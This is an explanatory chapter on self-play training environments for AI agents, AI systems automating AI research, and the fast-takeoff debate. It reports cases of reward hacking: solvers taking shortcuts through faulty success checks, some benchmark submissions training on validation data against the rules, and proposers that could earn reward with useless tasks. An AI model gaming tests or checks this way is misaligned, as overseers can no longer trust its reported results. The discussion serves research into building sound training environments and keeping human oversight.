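Most of the work an AI agent might do, such as managing orders or repairing software, has no equivalent of Lean to supply the rules and check the results. Someone has to build an environment for the agent and write code that checks whether it succeeded. Three recent systems give different parts of this job to the model. SPADE writes whole environments, Explorer-Zero looks for tasks in environments that people have built, and Self-play SWE-RL plants bugs in real software.

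### A world written as code

An environment has more parts than an arithmetic question, which needs only some text and an answer. It needs a state, which records how things stand, and transitions, which determine how each action changes the state. It also needs a reward and code to check whether the agent has reached the goal. Programmers usually make all this available through two functions, `reset` and `step`. `reset` starts a new game and returns the first thing the agent sees. `step` takes an action, updates the state, and returns what the agent sees next, its reward and whether the game is over.

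Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, illustrate the format with a word-guessing game. A simplified version looks like this:

```python
import random

class GuessTheWord:
    def reset(self):
        self.word = random.choice(["spade", "trace", "lemon", "graph"])
        self.turns_left = 6
        return "Guess a five-letter word in six tries."

    def step(self, guess):
        self.turns_left -= 1
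        feedback = "".join(g if g == w else "-"
                           for g, w in zip(guess, self.word))
        won = (guess == self.word)
        over = won or self.turns_left == 0
        return feedback, int(won), over
```

The state is the hidden word and the number of turns left. If the word is "trace" and the agent guesses "grace", `step` returns "-race", a reward of 0, and a signal that the game continues. If the agent then guesses "trace", it gets a reward of 1 and the game ends.

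In a written world, the checking code can run without errors and still check the wrong thing. If the programmer of this game had written `guess in self.word` instead of `guess == self.word`, Python would accept any fragment of the word, and the guess "a" would win. Absolute Zero didn't have this problem, because whatever its programs returned was the right answer by definition.

### How SPADE uses hints to measure regret

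SPADE uses one language model as both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a document, such as a page from a physics forum, and writes a Python game inspired by it. The solver then plays the game for up to 25 turns. A Python program can describe almost any world, whereas PAIRED's designer could only place walls, a start and a goal.

PAIRED needed a second agent to estimate regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the learner's. SPADE uses a hint instead. The proposer looks at the code of its finished game and writes a few sentences of advice, which may include a strategy but not the exact answer. The solver plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the estimate is

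regret = average score with the hint − average score without it

In one game, the hint revealed almost the whole pattern of measurements to make, and the average score rose from 0 to 1. In another, it narrowed the range of settings to search, and the score rose from 0.30 to 0.65.

Hints can also mislead. For the smaller models that Liu and colleagues trained, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, measured regret was below zero for long stretches. SPADE counts negative regret as zero and bases only 40 percent of the proposer's reward on regret. That part of the reward reaches its maximum at a regret of 0.15. The other 60 percent depends on the solver's win rate without the hint. This part is highest for win rates between 0.4 and 0.6 and falls to zero at 0.15 and 0.85.

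The table applies these rules to five invented games in which every attempt scores 0 or 1:

| Game | With hint | Without hint | Regret | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Already mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Random password that the hint reveals | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |

The learnable game earns the full 0.4 for regret. Its win rate without the hint is 0.15 below the preferred range, so it earns 40% of the remaining 0.6, or 0.24. The impossible and mastered games earn nothing, as intended.

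The solver can't learn anything from the password game or the coin toss. Regret alone would give the password game the highest score, and the win-rate component reduces its reward. But that component also gives the coin toss the maximum win-rate score, so the coin toss's total reward is almost as high as the learnable game's.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the proposer and solver reach an equilibrium, the solver plays every valid game optimally without hints. The proof assumes that a hint always leads to optimal play and that the solver can learn to play equally well without it. The second assumption does not hold in the password game.

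### SPADE's results

The main run trained a 30-billion-parameter model for 400 steps, with 24 games per step. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 58.3. Training the same model on the best fixed set of environments, 400 written by people, raised its average to 53.0.

| Benchmarks | Before training | Human-written environments | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (two tests) | 67.5 | 63.4 | 68.6 |
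| Graduate-level science | 70.4 | 69.8 | 75.8 |
| Programming | 43.2 | 42.5 | 47.3 |
| Reasoning puzzles (four types) | 38.3 | 46.3 | 51.5 |

Most of SPADE's gain came from the puzzles, which are the tests most like its training games. Training on the human-written environments improved only the puzzle scores and lowered the others, so part of SPADE's 5.3-point lead over that baseline comes from the baseline's losses. The lead was only 1.6 points for the 4B model and 1.7 for the 8B model. SPADE's score is also slightly optimistic, because it was taken from the point in training where SPADE did best on these same benchmarks.

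In a second experiment, the proposer wrote simulated services such as a bank or a help desk. Each had a set of tools and three to five user instructions, which arrived one at a time. The solver earned a reward only if it completed all the instructions. After training, the 30B model scored higher on three tests of how well agents use tools, rising from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, from 49.0 to 54.7 on the multi-turn part of BFCL and from 49.0 to 52.6 on τ²-bench. Liu and colleagues note that the gain was largest where the test most resembled the generated tasks. They had designed their instructions to the proposer around the type of task in these tests, although the proposer never saw the test tasks.

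### What the documents and memory contributed

SPADE's proposer draws on 15,000 documents about mathematics and science, along with a memory of up to 200 earlier games. The memory records each game's regret, and the proposer uses high-regret games as starting points for new ones. Liu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system one or two at a time:

| Version | Average on the eight benchmarks |
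|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Reward based on how unusual the solver's score was, instead of hints | 55.9 |
| Games for two skills instead of six | 53.7 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No memory | 53.2 |
| Fixed set of games written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model | 53.0 |
| Before training | 50.2 |
| Untrained proposer and no memory | 40.5 |

Without documents, the games became repetitive, much as R-Zero's questions did. By a standard measure of variety, 100 of SPADE's games were equivalent to 68 completely different ones, while 100 games from the version without documents were equivalent to only 4. That version once produced the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. With documents, the games stayed varied for all 400 steps. This comparison is stronger evidence for grounding than the earlier one between SPICE and R-Zero, because it covers the later part of training, when ungrounded systems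 decline.

Variety alone wasn't enough to improve the solver. An untrained proposer with no memory made games as varied as SPADE's, but training on them lowered the solver's score by almost ten points. This version lacked both proposer training and memory, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Removing only the memory from SPADE lowered the solver's score by 5.1 points without reducing variety, which suggests that the memory helped the proposer find the right difficulty.

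Even with the full system, most games were too easy or too hard for the solver. The share of games that the solver won between 20 and 80 percent of the time rose from 16 percent early in training to 31 percent near the end.

### Faulty games that pass the checks

SPADE's basic filter loads each game, calls `reset` and tries a few actions. It discards games that crash, and the proposer gets up to five attempts to write a working one. About 85 percent of the programs ran as written, and automatic repairs fixed a common formatting error in many of the rest.

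The tool-use environments go through two more checks. The first runs every success test on the starting state to catch tests that crash. In the second, a language model looks for instructions that the solver can't complete or that are already complete at the start.

These filters catch broken programs more reliably than bad games. The code that Liu and colleagues published includes a game, from the start of training, in which the player tries to keep a car owned jointly with a grandfather. The proposer's instructions required a game that takes several actions to win, but the player can win this one on the first move by choosing "talk to grandpa about transferring title" from the opening list of actions.

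Liu and colleagues present a game from step 384, about the thermodynamics of a gas, as an example of the more structured games that appeared later in training. Winning takes four moves, but each reply lists the next action the player needs, so the player doesn't have to do any physics.

The tool-use filters also missed errors. In a help-desk environment from step 392, the first instruction is to find all new high-priority tickets. The success test checks only that two such tickets exist, which is true from the start, so using any tool completes the instruction. In a banking environment, the user asks to pay an invoice from a checking account, but the test doesn't check which account the solver used.

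The proposer's reward limits the damage, because a game with an easy shortcut stops earning the proposer a reward once the solver wins it every time. Until then, training still rewards the solver for taking the shortcut. This is one reason to judge such systems by outside tests rather than by their scores in their own games.

### Explorer-Zero: doing a task before setting it

Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, a separate team from SPADE's, avoided many of these errors by using worlds that people had already built. Two of them, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, are text-based simulations of household chores and science experiments. The third, AppWorld, imitates apps such as Spotify, Amazon and Venmo. Explorer-Zero uses these worlds without their human-written training tasks, and creates its own as follows:

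1. The proposer explores the world and declares a task that it could do there.
2. It carries out the task, marking subtasks as it completes them. The system saves the state of the world after each subtask and at the end.
3. The proposer writes a final description of the task. A filter rejects proposals with repeated subtasks, or with descriptions that mention apps or objects the proposer never encountered.
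4. The system resets the world, and the solver attempts the task from the description alone. A program compares the states it reaches with the saved ones.

For example, the proposer took a plate from a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge, marked that as a subtask and put the plate back. The solver's task was then "Cool a plate and put it in a cabinet."

The solver earns 1 if its final state matches the saved one, and otherwise the share of subtasks it completed. This partial credit matters most for hard tasks. If the solver succeeds 1 percent of the time, there is an 85 percent chance that all 16 attempts in a training group will fail. Without partial credit, those attempts would all score 0, and training could not favor one over another. A group would need 299 attempts to reduce the chance of this below 5 percent.

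With partial credit, though, a failed attempt can earn as much as a success if it completes every subtask, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The plate task has only one subtask, so a solver that cools the plate but never puts it away still earns 1.

The proposer's reward combines R-Zero's difficulty formula, which peaks at 1 when the solver succeeds half the time, with 0.3 for each subtask and 0.3 for each type of action. Three subtasks and three types of action would add 1.8, more than ideal difficulty earns. This could encourage the proposer to pad its tasks, but Liu and colleagues found that rewarding subtasks increased the share of the proposer's steps that contributed to the final task.

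The table shows how many AppWorld test tasks a 30B agent completed after different kinds of training:

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 25.15% |
| Tasks written without exploring, with the solver's most common result as the answer | 29.46% |
| Explorer-Zero without subtasks | 45.83% |
| Self-Challenging, the best earlier self-play method tested | 51.93% |
| Explorer-Zero | 59.67% |
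| Human-written tasks | 62.65% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 69.20% |

Exploring first improved results substantially, and subtasks added almost 14 points more. The three-point gap between Explorer-Zero and human-written tasks is about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations. A 4B agent did comparatively worse in the other two worlds, scoring 85 percent against 96 in ALFWorld and 43 against 50 in ScienceWorld. Combining the two kinds of training worked best in all three worlds, but the combination also had 200 more training steps than human-written tasks alone.

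### Possible tasks and useful tasks

Explorer-Zero avoids the impossible tasks that SPADE has to filter out, because some series of actions must lead to any state its proposer has reached. However, people may have no reason to want to reach some of these states.

In one AppWorld example, the proposer deleted everything from a user's Amazon cart, then created a reminder, "Review high-cost Amazon purchases", to follow up on the deleted items. The user hadn't bought those items and no longer had a list of them. The task is possible, the program can check it, and it gives the solver practice with two apps, but it makes little sense as a request.

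Conjecturers in formal mathematics face the same problem. Explorer-Zero relies on instructions to propose tasks that a user might plausibly request, and on whatever the model learned in pretraining about what people want. The final evaluation uses AppWorld's human-written tasks, so the results show that practising on generated tasks helped with requests that people consider realistic.

The saved state can also be a poor test of whether a solver did what the description asked. If the description is vague, a solver might fulfil it in a sensible way that differs from the proposer's, and the program would mark it wrong. The comparison rules ignore some differences, such as which of two apples the agent moved, but people had to write those rules for each world. The method also needs a world whose state the system can reset and compare, which excludes the live web.

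### Planting bugs in real software

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses real code repositories as environments. One model again plays both roles. As the proposer, it works out how to run a repository's tests, breaks the code, then deletes or weakens tests that would reveal the damage. As the solver, it is shown the broken code and what was removed from the tests, and must make all the relevant tests pass.

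The system checks each bug by running the code. The chosen tests must pass on the original software, and enough of them must fail once the bug is in place. Restoring any one of the files the proposer changed must also fix at least one failing test, which ensures that each changed file contributes to the bug. Before marking a repair, the system restores the original tests in case the solver has altered them. It also removes the repository's history so the solver can't look up the original code.

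A bug that fails these checks earns the proposer −1. A valid bug earns −0.8 if the solver always or never repairs it. Otherwise it earns 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the solve rate, so the proposer earns 0.775 if the solver succeeds once in eight attempts and 0.1 if it succeeds four times. But replacing this formula with a simple reward for passing the checks made almost no difference. Wei and colleagues suspect that a solve rate from a few attempts is too noisy to teach the proposer much.

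The instructions for making bugs mattered more. When Wei and colleagues only asked for bugs, the proposer made trivial one-line changes. Telling it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and also telling it to undo past improvements recorded in the repository's history worked best. The solver's failed repairs provided further bugs.

Training raised a 32B model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout the run, the model stayed ahead of a version trained on the same repositories with human-written problem descriptions and tests. Training only on bugs saved from earlier runs worked less well, which suggests that generating new bugs during training helps. The run lasted 150 steps, so it doesn't show whether the gains would continue.

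Wei and colleagues say that their method needs no human-labelled problems or test commands. It still uses a great deal of human work. People wrote the software, the tests that decide whether a repair succeeds and the improvements that the proposer undoes, and they installed everything each repository needs to run. A later system, *SWE-growth* (2026), relies on people more directly, because its proposer learns to create bugs from problems that developers have already fixed.

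### What each system makes and what it borrows

| | SPADE | Explorer-Zero | Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | The model writes it | People built the simulator | People wrote the software |
| Tasks | The model writes them | The model finds them by exploring | The model creates them by breaking code |
| Verifier | Code that the model writes | States that the model reached, compared by human-written rules | Mostly human-written tests, which the model selects |
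| Other human material | Documents | None beyond the instructions | Repository history |
| Main weakness | Checks that test the wrong thing | Tasks that nobody would want | Needs existing software with good tests |

All three also start from a pretrained model and depend on detailed human instructions. SPADE comes closest to making everything itself, and its verifier is the least reliable of the three.

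These proposers differ from an opponent in Go. Wei and colleagues expect extensive self-play in two-player zero-sum games to reach superhuman strength, given enough computing power and a large enough model. But they point out that a clever enough proposer can earn its maximum reward while teaching the solver nothing. It could write a test that fails at random, like the coin toss in the SPADE example, or hide a fault in code too tangled to understand. It could also keep making one kind of problem harder, such as multiplying longer and longer numbers, and neglect everything else.

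They therefore recommend grounding the proposer in large amounts of varied, real material and keeping it close to its original instructions. AlphaZero needed no such limit, because finding better ways to win always made it a more useful opponent.

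## AI research as a training environment

Self-play SWE-RL could use real code repositories because the software came with tests. Some AI research can be scored just as clearly, but much of it cannot, so how much a model could learn this way depends on the kind of research.

### Research as a series of decisions

In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the current code and data, the results of past experiments and the remaining computing budget. An action is an edit or an experiment. The computer runs the code, which determines the next state, and the reward is a measurement, such as a program's speed or a newly trained model's accuracy.

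One example comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI models plan experiments. A researcher has about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's average *loss* on new text, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that come next. A simple first experiment gives each language an equal share, which means repeating the 12 million tokens of Zulu between four and five times. The results include a separate loss for each language, so the researcher can see where to try better filtering or fewer repeats.

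A Go player can see the whole state of the game on the board, but a researcher often can't tell why a score changed. A disappointing result may mean that the idea is wrong, that the code has a bug or that the random starting weights were unlucky. A researcher who tries many ideas on the same data may also find one that works only on that data. TasteVal therefore shows its researchers a score on a validation set and bases the final result on a separate test set.

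### Three kinds of research and five features of Go

Some AI research is engineering with an exact score, such as making a program faster or training a model to a target loss in less time. Other experiments use a proxy, an easy measurement that should predict a harder one. For example, a researcher might test an idea on a small model, hoping it will also improve a large one. A third kind of work is choosing which questions to pursue and whether to abandon the prevailing approach for a new one. It may take years to find out whether that choice was right.

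| Feature of Go | Engineering with an exact score | Experiments with a proxy | Choosing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, cheap simulator | Real computers, often fast | Real computers, often slow and costly | None |
| Fixed and complete rules | Yes, until the hardware changes | Only for a while | No |
| Indisputable score | Yes, apart from noise in measurements | For the proxy but not for the real goal | No |
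| Two-player zero-sum play | No | No | No |
| Same task in training and in use | Usually | Only if small-scale results hold at large scale | Unclear |

AI experiments already run on computers, so they don't need a simulator, but running many of them takes a lot of time and compute. AlphaGo Zero could look ahead 1,600 times before a move in about 0.4 seconds, whereas a researcher who wants the results of 1,600 experiments has to run them all.

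A model that predicts experiment results could reduce the need to run experiments, much as MuZero's learned model replaced the rules of the game in its search. Jaffe and Sherburn asked AI models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and measured the errors relative to the usual change from one experiment to the next. Predicting that the last score would repeat gave an error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because training and scoring vary randomly. The models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. They could help a researcher skip some unpromising experiments, but their forecasts are far less reliable than a program that applies a game's rules.

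The rules of AI research also change, unlike those of Go, so a lesson about research can go out of date. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who recently rebuilt AlphaGo with the help of AI agents, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that some of KataGo's tricks for learning faster matter less on newer chips. He also suspects that many such improvements overlap, so combining two may help less than their separate results suggest.

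In experiments that use a proxy, even an accurate score may leave out part of the goal. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so an automated researcher rewarded only for lowering it would earn nothing for inventing a better reinforcement learning method.

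None of the three kinds of research has an opponent. The nearest equivalent is the researcher's own best result so far, which it has to beat. A copy of the learner is always an even match, but the best result gets harder to beat as the easy improvements run out, and someone or something then has to find new problems.

An idea may work in a small experiment but not in a large training run, or the reverse. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. In the example, this design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Davidson expects such effects to make little difference to forecasts of an intelligence explosion, but a learner that experimented only at the smaller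 scale would get little reward for discovering the design.

### What the trials would cost

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run. Suppose an automated researcher needed the same number of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn price an hour on an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at $2.50. The table uses that price and assumes a cluster of 100,000 chips that are never idle.

| Experiments | GPU-hours | Cost | Time on the cluster |
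|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million at 1 GPU-hour each | 4.9 million | $12.25 million | 2 days |
| 4.9 million at 1,000 GPU-hours each | 4.9 billion | $12.25 billion | 5.6 years |
| 49,000 at 1,000 GPU-hours each | 49 million | $122.5 million | 20 days |
| 49,000 at 1 GPU-hour, then the best 490 at 1,000 | 539,000 | $1.35 million | 5 hours |

Any large AI company could afford the scenario in the first row. The second would be a huge investment even for the richest, and it would take too long to be useful. The third row shows the effect of learning from a hundredth as many trials, and the fourth adds cheap screening.

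Nobody knows how many experiments an automated researcher would need. It might need fewer than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played, because AlphaGo Zero started from random play and a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge about AI research. SPADE, for example, improved its model with only about 300,000 plays of its generated games. But AlphaGo Zero got a training target at every move, while an experiment may take much longer than a game of Go and produce a single score, though its logs can also be informative.

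Screening saves money only if the cheap experiments identify the right ideas. In Davidson's example, an automated researcher would probably discard the mixture-of-experts design during screening, because many minor adjustments also produce a 10 percent gain in a small model.

Computing power still matters when most progress comes from better algorithms, partly because experiments are expensive. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in AI capabilities, but he still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These views are compatible, since researchers need compute to find out which algorithms are better.

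Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt to describe how the two inputs combine:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, ten times as much labor makes progress about 3.5 times as fast if compute stays the same, and ten times as fast if compute also increases tenfold. The exponents are uncertain, but whatever their values, extra researchers, human or AI, help less when they have to share the same chips.

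### Results on exact scores

AlphaTensor, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, is the system in this area most similar to AlphaZero. It looks for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications, and treats the search as a one-player game. The game starts with a three-dimensional array that represents the problem. Each move subtracts a simple pattern corresponding to one multiplication, and the game ends when only zeros remain. The list of moves is then a correct method for multiplying the matrices, and a shorter list gives a faster method.

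AlphaTensor trained on its own games, using a search like AlphaZero's. It also trained on problems made by adding randomly chosen terms together, so that those terms were a known solution. It found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications in an arithmetic with only 0 and 1. The previous best method, from 1969, took 49. AlphaTensor made this discovery while producing much of its own training material, but people first had to turn the problem into a game.

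AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works on a much wider range of problems. Gemini models suggest changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for the next round. One result made an important part of Gemini's training software 23 percent faster, which shortened Gemini's overall training time by about 1 percent. AI-driven research thus helped build a later AI model, although people chose the problem and wrote the test.

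In 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a simple version of this process. An agent receives about 630 lines of training code and a scoring program that it can't change. As ExoBrain (2026) describes it, the agent makes one change, trains a model for five minutes and keeps the change if the score improves. Over two days on a single GPU, it ran about 700 experiments and found around 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3 percent. That is close to the minimum that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted for a training task.

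With 700 attempts, some apparent improvements will be due to luck. Even if none of the changes had any effect and the scores varied at random, about 16 would score more than two standard deviations better than average. A full training run is a stronger test. adlrocha reports in *Auto-research* that the improvements together cut the time to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 on eight H100s from 2.02 hours to 1.80. A full run uses well over 100 times as much computing as a five-minute trial, so at least some of the gains held at a larger scale. But others did not reappear in the next session, and Karpathy called the results "fragile".

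Evaluators now use similar tasks to judge how much AI models could speed up AI research. METR (2026), which tests models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn cite earlier METR research in which agents were nearly as cost-effective as expert researchers on this type of optimization problem.

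### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

An agent can try almost anything when the score is exact and a trial takes five minutes, but it has to choose its experiments well when each one takes hours. TasteVal measures this skill separately from programming. The model under test only describes experiments and interprets the results, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt at one of the eight tasks gets 40 hours on one H100.

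Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They compared how much computing a model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours of computing and the model needs 10, the model's *compute multiplier* is 2. Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differed enormously between tasks. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert.

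The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of compute, has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Much of the recent progress has therefore come from reaching good results with less compute.

The models still have some poor habits. The strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom gave up on an idea partway through.

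Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having an AI model with web access sort 540 final submissions into four groups. "Tuned" submissions followed a known recipe, "composed" ones combined known methods, "modified" ones changed the structure of a known method, and "invented" ones contained something that was not in the literature. None counted as invented. None of the human submissions did either, and only 8 percent of those counted as modified. The experiment shows that nobody needed to invent anything to do well at these tasks in 40 GPU-hours, not that the models are less inventive than experts.

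Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four of the tasks without showing the models a score. They removed the validation data and told the models that a hidden test existed, but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison with human experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores.

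Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess at the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and those tests often predicted the real score poorly. An AI system that makes its own research environments would have to build such tests routinely, and a bad test would lead it to pursue the wrong improvements. Opus 5.0's approach seems better, but Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest that even a capable researcher does much better with a reliable verifier.

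### Choosing questions

TasteVal gives its researchers a well-defined problem. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a much less structured test, in which agents received the central research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. The original authors graded the agents' papers and clearly rejected both. Another model in a different setup failed in the same ways.

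Two papers are a small sample, and people who have already answered a question may prefer answers that resemble their own. The failures are still striking compared with the TasteVal results from the same year. The agents were given the question but had to decide what would count as an answer, which TasteVal's scoring program does for its researchers.

Jang had a similar experience while rebuilding AlphaGo, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The project had once needed a team at DeepMind and millions of dollars, but now took a few thousand dollars of rented computing. The agents ran experiments from short descriptions, plotted the results and suggested explanations. They were good at raising a given score, and could rewrite the code for loading data or notice a weak training signal in one layer of the network.

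However, the agents were not good at choosing the next experiment or noticing when a line of research had stopped making sense. Jang spent several experiments having the program search old positions again before deciding that it probably wasn't worth the effort. He had to make that kind of decision himself, and often had to ask the right question before an agent would find a bug.

This is one person's account, and the models have improved since. On TasteVal, Opus 4.8 was slightly below the expert standard, at 0.84, while Opus 5.5 is well above it. The weakness in choosing experiments may therefore have largely disappeared, at least when there is a clear score. TasteVal doesn't measure the separate skill of knowing when to give up on a question.

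Two other benchmarks come closer to doing so by comparing models' preferences with people's. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers went on to publish in four areas of computer science. The agents fell well short of the human communities, and were better at finding the general directions people were pursuing than at turning them into concrete approaches.

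The task in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, while the researchers' estimated agreement with each other was 77 percent. With only 92 pairs, the model's result is barely distinguishable from the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Neither benchmark can establish which proposals are best. A proposal for a new paradigm would probably match few published papers and divide the experts. A model trained on these scores would learn to choose what researchers already like, much as a model trained to imitate human Go players learns to play like them. That could be useful, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed such an imitator because it was trained on a different standard, whether it won.

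The equivalent standard in research is whether an idea turns out to matter, which can take a very long time to find out. Jang's example is deep learning, which researchers had to believe in for decades before it succeeded. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubts that any automatic procedure in 2015 could have recognized the importance of a paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing, because it would have looked like any other paper with a graph. Delay also limits how often a learner can correct itself. If it takes two years to find out whether an idea matters, a learner gets only five rounds of feedback in a decade, however many questions it pursues at once.

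### Doing research and learning from it

A model can do excellent research without getting better at it. AlphaEvolve's language models don't update their weights as they search for better programs, and neither do the agents in TasteVal or Karpathy's project, though they can all read their earlier results. AlphaTensor is the exception because it trained on its own attempts, but only at one kind of mathematical problem.

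An AI system's research can improve its successors in two ways. It can produce a better training method, as AlphaEvolve did when it made Gemini's training faster. Or developers can train the next model on the research itself, by rewarding it for choosing experiments that worked. The second way is closer to AlphaZero, which trained on games it played against itself. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training models directly to choose experiments, and that progress on TasteVal may be a side effect of general improvement.

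Suppose a company trained a model on tasks like TasteVal's for 400 steps, as in SPADE's main run, with 24 tasks per step and 16 attempts at each. At $282 per attempt, this would cost about $43 million. A large company could afford that, and would pay less than the public price to run its own models. Time is a bigger obstacle. Each attempt takes at least 40 hours, so 400 steps in sequence would take about 22 months. Shorter tasks or overlapping steps would reduce this. Buying more chips would not help much, because each step depends on the one before.

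Someone would also have to produce the tasks. Each of TasteVal's eight tasks took about 30 hours to design and build, and then had to withstand deliberate attempts to cheat. Even so, some of the models' submissions broke the rules, most often by training on the validation data. Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the leading models' final submissions, and they attribute this partly to careful design. A model that wrote its own research tasks would have to design them just as carefully, or its successor would learn to exploit their flaws.

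A developer may also have reasons to keep people involved. Kaplan argues that, because of uncertainty about alignment, AI companies must avoid letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. People could, for example, continue to write the tests or approve the research goals, which would slow the process but make errors easier to catch.

Jang proposes training automated researchers on Go. A researcher would try to build a better Go program, or predict how well a change to one would work, and games against a strong program such as KataGo would check the result. The research would involve many of the same problems as work on language models, but with small budgets and a score that is hard to fake. Patel points out that even in Go, the discovery of an important new phenomenon would be hard to score.

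The proposal also depends on skills transferring from Go to other research. In what he calls a non-rigorous argument for transfer, Jang says that DeepMind's researchers started with games and now build good language models. Patel replies that many people used to blame Google's slow start in language models on its attachment to older methods. This history is weak evidence for either view, since the researchers learned about much more than games. A better test would train one automated researcher on Go projects and compare it with a copy that lacks this training on problems like TasteVal's.

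## Does the precedent support a fast takeoff?

In a *fast takeoff*, AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within about a year. Since October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, people have argued over whether it makes a fast takeoff more likely.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson concluded in 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about whether "foom", their word for one AI system rapidly outgrowing the rest of the world, was plausible. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence that it was. As he recalled it, Hanson expected powerful AI to need much accumulated knowledge and specialized parts from many companies, which would stop any one lab from getting far ahead. AlphaGo Zero came from a single lab, had a simpler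 design than its predecessors, and played better than they did without using centuries of human Go knowledge. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far stronger than all of them, without any AI improving its own design.

Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. Someone who expected slow progress could still say that the real world is full of facts that even a very fast learner can't pick up quickly. He asked people who believed this to write it down and watch for evidence against it.

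Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like linear regression or a fast way to sort a list. Computer science has many such tools, each superhuman at something. But software that does many different things combines large numbers of them, and most of the effort goes into managing the combination. A fast takeoff would need a system whose abilities are as broad as the economy, so he thought one more tool was very little evidence for or against it.

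Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a single invention can transform a product, but nations grow through many small improvements that teams share with each other. A Go program is like a product in scope, while human-level AI would be more like a nation. Hanson also told Open Philanthropy (2016), a grantmaker, that the brain seems to consist of many different modules, so improving one of them would do little for the whole.

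Later systems support Yudkowsky on one point and Hanson on another. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, also works for images, sound and robot control. This favors Yudkowsky, because one fairly simple design covers far more than board games. But the Transformer became broadly capable by learning from an enormous amount of human knowledge. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. Companies then pay hundreds of experts per skill for more examples. Patel also suspects that open models stay within about four months of the best closed ones because data drives most progress and rivals can extract it from a model's public outputs. If so, Hanson has so far been right to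 doubt that one lab would pull far ahead.

AlphaGo Zero showed that a powerful learning algorithm could be simple, but its success without human game data was a poor guide to how much human material a broadly capable system would need.

### Davidson's three phases

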